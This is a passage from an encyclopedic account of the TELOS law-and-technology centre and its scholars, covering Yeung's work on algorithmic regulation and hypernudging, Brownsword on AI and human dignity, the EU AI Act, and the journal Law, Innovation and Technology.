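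In the 2017 article, Yeung collected objections to the legitimacy of such systems from law, surveillance studies and research on data. In the later essay, she and Ulbricht warn that the systems can reinforce discrimination against people who are already disadvantaged. Because the systems are opaque and look objective, they can also weaken people's rights and shift power towards those who run them. Ulbricht and Yeung cite a United Nations report on digital welfare systems, which found that governments were using them to narrow the group of people who receive benefits and to impose harsher penalties, while speaking of modernisation. They add that contact-tracing apps did much less to slow COVID-19 than their supporters had expected.

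TELOS itself held a workshop on algorithmic regulation in July 2017 with a research centre at the London School of Economics. The papers were published as *Algorithmic Regulation* (Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017). In one of them, Lodge and Andrea Mennicken suggested that organisations might find it harder to fool a regulator who can search a very large amount of data than to manipulate a few performance targets. They also noted that work by Alex Griffiths and others had shown how difficult it is to assess complex organisations by algorithm, and that more data did not necessarily help regulators predict failures.

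After moving to Birmingham, Yeung wrote *Responsibility and AI* (2019), a study for the Council of Europe on who should be held responsible when AI systems harm human rights.

### Brownsword on smart machines

In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, Brownsword (2017) asks whether human dignity now gives regulators a reason to stop the development of machines such as AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The title also refers to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a people afraid of their machines destroy every invention of the previous 271 years.

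He does not think losing a board game threatens dignity. The first case he treats as serious is a digital assistant that runs much of a person's life. Consulting it as a critical friend is harmless, but someone who routinely lets it decide moral questions may stop developing their own judgement. This would damage dignity in his most basic sense, which is freely choosing to do right. He suggests that an assistant might prompt people to ask moral questions, but that giving moral advice may be "one functionality too many". Anyone can now ask a general-purpose chatbot for such advice, so a regulator would find this limit much harder to impose than it looked in 2017.

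The next case is the driverless car that must hit either one person or several. Brownsword thinks it should minimise deaths, since few drivers would do better in a split second. Where one person will die either way, for example either the passenger or a child in a tunnel, he accepts that reasonable people disagree. He suggests that the community could debate a default, which each passenger could then confirm or replace with their own view.

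Brownsword thinks a machine that takes a life should be judged by whether its design follows the considered moral judgement of its designers and of the community that allowed it. If it does, he argues, people made the decision earlier and have not handed it over to a machine. He therefore rejects the common view that a human must be "in the loop" whenever a machine takes a life. He applies the same test to autonomous weapons, though he adds that war itself already violates the conditions people need to live and act, and that such weapons might gradually reduce respect for human life.

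The test works best when designers can foresee what the machine will do. A community can hardly have judged a situation that nobody imagined, and a system that learns from data may behave in ways its designers did not choose. Brownsword himself calls it "perhaps optimistic" to assume that manufacturers will program cars as the community has agreed.

Brownsword is most worried about criminal justice. An airline's software might block John Doe from buying a ticket because it rates him as dangerous. That rating may be based on what similar people did, and Doe may be unable to find out the reason for it. Brownsword recalls a 1991 English tribunal case about a company that marked down credit applicants because of the debts of unrelated people who had lived at the same address. The tribunal accepted that this information helped predict who would repay, but held that using it was unfair. In criminal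 justice, Doe could lose his liberty through a similar error.

Brownsword suggests that people who hold a rights-based view of dignity might accept preventive technology only if it targets no more innocent people than human officials do. Even then, Doe's freedom to act conflicts with the safety of possible victims, and both belong to the global commons. The seat-belt lock raised the same difficulty for Brownsword's triple licence. He tentatively puts safety first and says the question needs more thought.

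He concludes that regulators should take precautions rather than destroy the machines. Where a technology might damage the commons, they may act before they are certain of the danger, even if this means giving up some benefits. For lesser harms, they should weigh the benefits against the risks. He proposes international agencies to watch over the commons and a commission in each country to organise public debate about what machines may do. He admits that effective international agencies may be "an impossible dream".

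Brownsword mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and imagines machines that keep a few humans in a zoo, but only in passing. He thought comprehensively intelligent machines might be some way off. He analyses a gradual and voluntary loss of control, in which people leave more and more decisions to machines. Yeung is mainly concerned with the power that algorithms give companies and governments over everyone else. Neither examines in these articles how an advanced AI system might escape the control of its own developers. Brownsword's rule of precaution would cover that danger, since it threatens the conditions for human existence, but he doesn't work out what the rule would require.

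### Later work on persons, insurance and contracts

Bournemouth University lists two chapters on AI that Brownsword published in 2025. In one, he asks whether treating AI as a legal person would be "simply a means to a regulatory end". The law already treats companies as persons, partly because this makes it easier to hold someone accountable, and a legislature could do the same for an AI system without believing that the system has any moral worth. In the other, he proposes an "all-risks" approach to regulating AI in insurance. He had already discussed the insurance industry in 2017, because insurers wanted to judge drivers by their Facebook pages.

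Brownsword also wrote *Governance of High-Risk AI Systems in Healthcare and Credit Scoring* (Bartsch, Behn and colleagues, 2025) with eleven others. The paper contains no experiment. It grew out of a panel discussion among researchers, most of them in information systems, about how to govern AI in two fields where mistakes can do serious harm. One of its main points is that the aims of good governance conflict. To make a credit-scoring system fairer, developers may need data on age, gender and ethnicity, which people have good reason to keep private, and the changes may make the system less accurate. Bartsch and colleagues conclude that information systems researchers are well placed to study these trade-offs. With so many authors, it is impossible to tell how much of this comes from Brownsword.

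Mateja Durovic, who later became the centre's deputy director, has worked on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. One could pay a passenger compensation as soon as a flight is late, but it could also lock a customer out of a rented car after one missed payment, before any court had considered whether the contract was fair. In a 2023 article with Chris Willett on smart contracts for consumers, Durovic argued for treating machines as "servants, not masters". This is similar to Brownsword's concern about technology that enforces itself, but Durovic approaches it through ordinary contract and consumer law.

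### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some of the practices that worried Yeung. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It has no exception for users who accepted the terms of service, which is consistent with Yeung's view that such consent is not enough.

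The ban covers much less than she criticises because it requires significant harm. She objects to deception even when it causes no measurable damage, and she fears a slow loss of independence that may never show up as a distinct injury. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is also not in itself harmful manipulation. A news feed that keeps people scrolling a little longer each evening is a typical hypernudge and would probably remain legal.

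The Act also prohibits using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. The ban covers the most extreme version of Brownsword's worry. It probably does not cover a tool such as COMPAS, which American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions, because COMPAS also uses a defendant's criminal record. Credit scoring remains legal, but *Artificial intelligence and financial services* notes that the EU classes it as high-risk.

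Ulbricht and Yeung commented on the Commission's proposal for the Act in 2021. They welcomed the move away from voluntary self-regulation, which many had thought sufficient in 2016, but found the way the proposal sorted systems by risk "fairly blunt". The term "hypernudging" has since reached practising lawyers. *Algorithmic power and the fragility of accountability*, published in Solicitors Journal, credits Yeung with the term and argues for stronger regulators. Her article resembles the Act's ban on manipulation, but concern about manipulative technology was already widespread when the drafters wrote the ban, so the resemblance is not evidence that they relied on her work.

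## The journal Law, Innovation and Technology and the edited books

Brownsword published several of the articles described above, including *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* and *Five conversations*, in *Law, Innovation and Technology*, a journal he co-founded with Han Somsen, a professor of EU law at Tilburg University. Lund University also lists Somsen as a professor of environmental law. The journal first appeared in 2009, two years after TELOS opened.

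According to the publisher's overview, *Law, Innovation and Technology* covers information technology, biotechnology, nanotechnology, neurotechnology, robotics and AI. The publisher also advertises it as the only journal to engage fully with the intersection of law and technology, but Brownsword himself sits on the boards of two others that cover part of the same ground, the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* and the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*. *Law, Innovation and Technology* does consider all these technologies together, as Kirby had praised TELOS for doing.

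The journal's first publisher was Hart, a law specialist in Oxford. The Bookseller's *Bloomsbury acquires Hart Publishing for £6.5m* reported Hart's sale, and Bloomsbury later passed its 21 Hart law journals to Routledge, part of Taylor & Francis. According to the transfer record of ISSN (2015), the body that gives journals their identifying numbers, this journal moved on 1 May 2015, starting with volume 7. It still appears twice a year. CQVIP's *Law, Innovation and Technology*, an entry in a Chinese index, lists 250 articles and 3,688 citations, or about 15 per article. The index's 2025 edition gives an impact factor of 2.4, which is roughly the average number of citations in a year to each article from the previous two years.

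It is less clear who edits the journal now. Brownsword and Somsen signed an editorial together in 2021. Bournemouth University's *Roger Brownsword*, a profile that lists books from 2025, calls him "a founding general editor", but that would still be true if he no longer edited the journal. Tilburg University's *Law, Innovation and Technology* records editorial work on the journal in 2025 without naming anyone. The entry's keyword is "Anthropocene", the present age, in which humans are reshaping the planet. That is Somsen's subject, so he was probably still involved.

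### The link with TELOS

*Law, Innovation and Technology* was probably not the centre's own journal. Its only documented link to TELOS is Roger Brownsword, who co-founded it while he was the centre's first director. Virginia Tech's *Roger Brownsword* lists the directorship and the editorship as separate roles, and his co-founder worked in another country. In its article on the centre's tenth anniversary, King's College London praised a handbook and three outside reports but did not mention the journal, which was then eight years old. The university would very likely have mentioned the journal if it had belonged to the centre.

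### The editorials of 2009 and 2021

Brownsword and Somsen (2009) opened the first issue of *Law, Innovation and Technology* with a 73-page editorial subtitled "a forum for debate". It set out their vision for the journal and a research agenda. They expected new technologies, books and official consultations to follow quickly, and in 2021 they thought they had been right about the pace. They had not known that Bitcoin was just appearing as they wrote, or that 3D printing would soon attract regulators' attention. Lawyers had also since begun to talk about "algorithmic" law.

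In a lecture the same year, which Bill Jones wrote up in *Regulating Technologies*, Brownsword divided the people who argue about new technologies into three camps. "Goals people" want innovation for the good of society, "rights people" ask whether those affected have consented, and "dignitarians" think in terms of duties and oppose enhancing human nature. He warned that rules might fail even after a regulator had chosen an aim. The regulator might be corrupt or short of money, file-sharers might reject the idea of copyright, and spam might arrive from outside the EU. He already worried that DNA profiling, security cameras and biometrics would squeeze out moral choice, but much of the lecture was about technology as something that needs regulating.

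By 2021 the emphasis had shifted to technology that regulates. Brownsword and Somsen (2021), in *Law, Innovation and Technology*, introduced a longer format of eight or nine articles an issue and asked contributors not to be afraid of large questions. They thought that Law 3.0, the COVID-19 pandemic and the Anthropocene had changed the field.

Under the first heading, they asked why anyone should respect the law if machines can govern better. Legal philosophers have traditionally given two kinds of reason for respecting a law one dislikes. The moral reason is that lawmakers are trying in good faith to do right by the community. The prudential reason is that life under imperfect rules is better than disorder or the arbitrary rule of the powerful. A machine that delivers almost perfect order weakens the prudential reason, and a machine with better moral judgement would weaken the moral one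 too.

The editors' best reply is that the comparison is mistaken, because authority is a relation between people and respect for a rule makes sense only where someone could break it. This reply explains what people would lose under government by machine, but it does not show that the loss would outweigh the crimes and accidents that machines might prevent.

Brownsword and Somsen, the editors, were also unimpressed by the EU's promise of "human-centric" AI. The European Commission was then planning to require "appropriate" human involvement in high-risk uses. It gave a hospital's appointment system as an example of a use that would not normally need legislation, and the editors supposed that surgery would be different. But they pointed out that nobody would know what "appropriate" meant until lawyers had worked out how much involvement was needed, and of what kind.

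The pandemic raised the question of when a government may override individual consent. Brownsword and Somsen preferred to treat a pandemic as a threat to the global commons, whose protection always takes priority, rather than as an emergency that temporarily weakens the case for consent. On their view, protection from slow threats takes priority too, and they named climate change, big data and surveillance.

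Their account has a drawback, because a government can always say that it is protecting the commons, even after an emergency ends. The editors knew that civil libertarians feared restrictions would outlast the danger. They wanted regulators to settle in advance when rights may be limited and what courts may review. West Germany did something like this in 1968, when parliament added emergency provisions to the constitution despite the objections of the novelist Heinrich Böll.

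The part on the Anthropocene is the boldest. Earth scientists have proposed nine "planetary boundaries", numerical limits on things like carbon dioxide and species loss, and warn that crossing them endangers human life. The limits interact in ways that ordinary regulators can hardly follow, so Brownsword and Somsen suggested that AI could set the standards and other technologies could enforce them. AI might even represent nature in court. They admitted that this would greatly restrict autonomy and property rights, but argued that few people would defend a right to destroy humanity gradually.

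They added that objections based on fairness lose much of their force for similar reasons. That conclusion is too hasty, because a limit on global emissions does not determine how much each country may emit, which is what governments mostly argue about.

The editorial therefore treats technology both as a danger to human agency and as a last resort. The editors wrote that each step towards technical control is a sign that earlier regulation failed, and they gave courts, the home of Law 1.0, more credit than regulators for recent constructive change. They ended with the last item on their 2009 agenda, which asked how far regulation and technology are part of the problem, or of the solution, in matters such as climate, health and food. In 2021 they thought regulation and technology could no longer be separated so neatly.

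### Other authors on AI

The journal has also published a good deal on AI by people outside TELOS. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020), Hin-Yan Liu, Matthijs Maas, John Danaher and three colleagues argued that lawyers who examine AI applications one at a time will miss how AI disrupts the legal system as a whole. Their model starts with what the technology newly allows people to do and traces how this creates a problem for the law. The law may then develop, be displaced by technology, or break down. Displacement is close to what Brownsword calls technological management, but here it is one of several possible outcomes.

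In *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, argued that countries' competition to develop AI would lead them to compete over its regulation too, because good rules can reduce risks, give companies legal certainty and encourage people to use the technology. She also asked how far countries' rules might converge instead, and whether that would be desirable. Her article complicates the editors' hopes for international stewardship of the commons, since a government that wants an advantage from its rules has a reason not to share them.

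In an article in the same issue as the 2021 editorial, Hubert Etienne criticised the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. He objected to using the answers to decide how cars should behave, because a count of preferences does not show what is right. Brownsword and Somsen cited the article where they asked whether government by technology can live up to its promise. Etienne's objection is also relevant to Brownsword's proposal that a community should choose a default for such cars. Brownsword wanted people to debate the matter first, which partly answers the objection, but they might still settle it by a vote, which also counts preferences.

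Editage's *Law, Innovation and Technology* lists six articles from February and March 2026, three of which concern courts or legal services: AI and judicial accountability in India, legal technology in Japan, and court software that blurs the line between administration and a judge's discretion. The article on court software applies the question of regulation by technology to judges. Another article is about what regulators who run AI sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision, can learn about cooperation from financial technology.

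### *Regulating Technologies* (2008)

The edited books have firmer links to events at King's. The first, Brownsword and Yeung's *Regulating Technologies*, came directly out of the centre's launch conference. A 2010 review, also titled *Regulating Technologies*, explains that the first half of the book treats technology as a tool of regulation and the second half treats it as a target. The conference programme included AI, but the second half of the book focuses on biotechnology, information technology, neurotechnology, nanotechnology and renewable energy. The first half seems to come closest to AI in its essays on surveillance and criminal justice.

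In one essay, Serge Gutwirth, Paul De Hert and Laurent De Sutter argued against Lessig, who had launched the centre. Lessig thought of law, social norms, markets and technology as four tools that a regulator can combine in the best proportions. The three replied that law has its own way of working and that lawyers cannot simply carry out an aim that someone else has set. They would let a new technology develop until it caused problems, and only then bring in the law, though they accepted that this was a gamble. Brownsword later recommended nearly the opposite for technologies that might damage the commons.

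Two essays in the second half particularly impressed the reviewer. Hailemichael Demissie feared a "nano-divide" between people who benefit from nanotechnology and those who do not, and wanted regulators to spread the benefits widely. Andrew Murray argued that internet users respond to rules in ways that change the rules' effects. He proposed that regulators model these responses and keep adjusting. His proposal resembles the feedback that Yeung later described in algorithmic systems.

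The contributors made modest claims for the field. Kirby closed the book with seven lessons, among them that doing nothing is also a decision and that regulation should have a sound scientific basis. The reviewer called the collection a first mark on "a rather blank page" and expected later books to supersede it.

### The *Oxford Handbook* (2017)

The claims were much larger by June 2017, when TELOS launched the *Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology* at its anniversary conference. Brownsword and Yeung edited it with Eloise Scotford, an environmental lawyer who, according to the bookseller buecher.de, left King's for University College London that year. King's presented the book as the outcome of a project by TELOS researchers, which ties it to the centre more closely than any other publication discussed here. Yeung said she wanted to move the subject from the "ghettoised margins"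 into the mainstream by showing that people who study different technologies share many of the same concerns.

The book's order reflects that aim. It begins with values such as liberty and equality, goes on to the challenges technology poses for law and regulation, and ends with policy areas such as health, public safety and the environment. AI can therefore come up under many headings, whereas in a book arranged by technology it would either have its own section or be left out.

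The focus of the chapters on crime changed between the two books. Benjamin Bowling, Amber Marks and Cian Murphy wrote about "crime control technologies" in the 2008 book. In the handbook, Bowling and Marks returned to the subject in "Automatic Justice?", written with Colman Keenan.

In their 2021 editorial, Brownsword and Somsen cited the handbook when they wrote that the field had come of age. Both had a stake in the book, since Brownsword had edited it and Somsen had written a chapter for it.

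### The *Cambridge Handbook* (2025)

Brownsword and Larry DiMatteo, an American scholar of contract law, edited *The Cambridge Handbook of the Governance of Technology*, which appeared online on 30 October 2025. They had organised a conference at King's on 17 and 18 May 2024 called "Governance of Technology: Discontent, Disruption, and Doubts", according to *Prof. Eliza MIK spoke at the conference “Governance of Technology”* (2024), a notice from CUHK Law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The notice does not mention TELOS. Bournemouth University lists a 2025 Cambridge book by the same editors under almost the same title as the conference. The handbook very probably grew out of the conference, though neither its editors nor the publisher has publicly said so.

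At the conference, Eliza Mik discussed what automated transactions and the widespread use of AI mean for private law, which governs contracts and other dealings between individuals. The 2007 conference had classed AI as a future technology, but by the time Mik spoke it was in everyday commercial use.

The handbook's opening chapter, *Law's Imperfect Governance* (Brownsword, 2025), starts from dissatisfaction with law itself. Brownsword warns that growing contempt for law may lead to disorder and even threaten human existence, but that using technology to correct law's faults may make human beings and their choices matter less. As with the triple licence, he first asks whether the new tools would leave the foundational conditions intact.

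Another chapter, *Technology’s Ability to Escape the Legal System* (2025), discusses how companies escape regulation. Some openly evade the rules. Others avoid them by making a product resemble something the law treats differently, or by stressing how it differs from what the law already covers. The chapter draws examples from fields including environmental protection and gambling, and considers how regulators can limit the risks of such products or capture their benefits.
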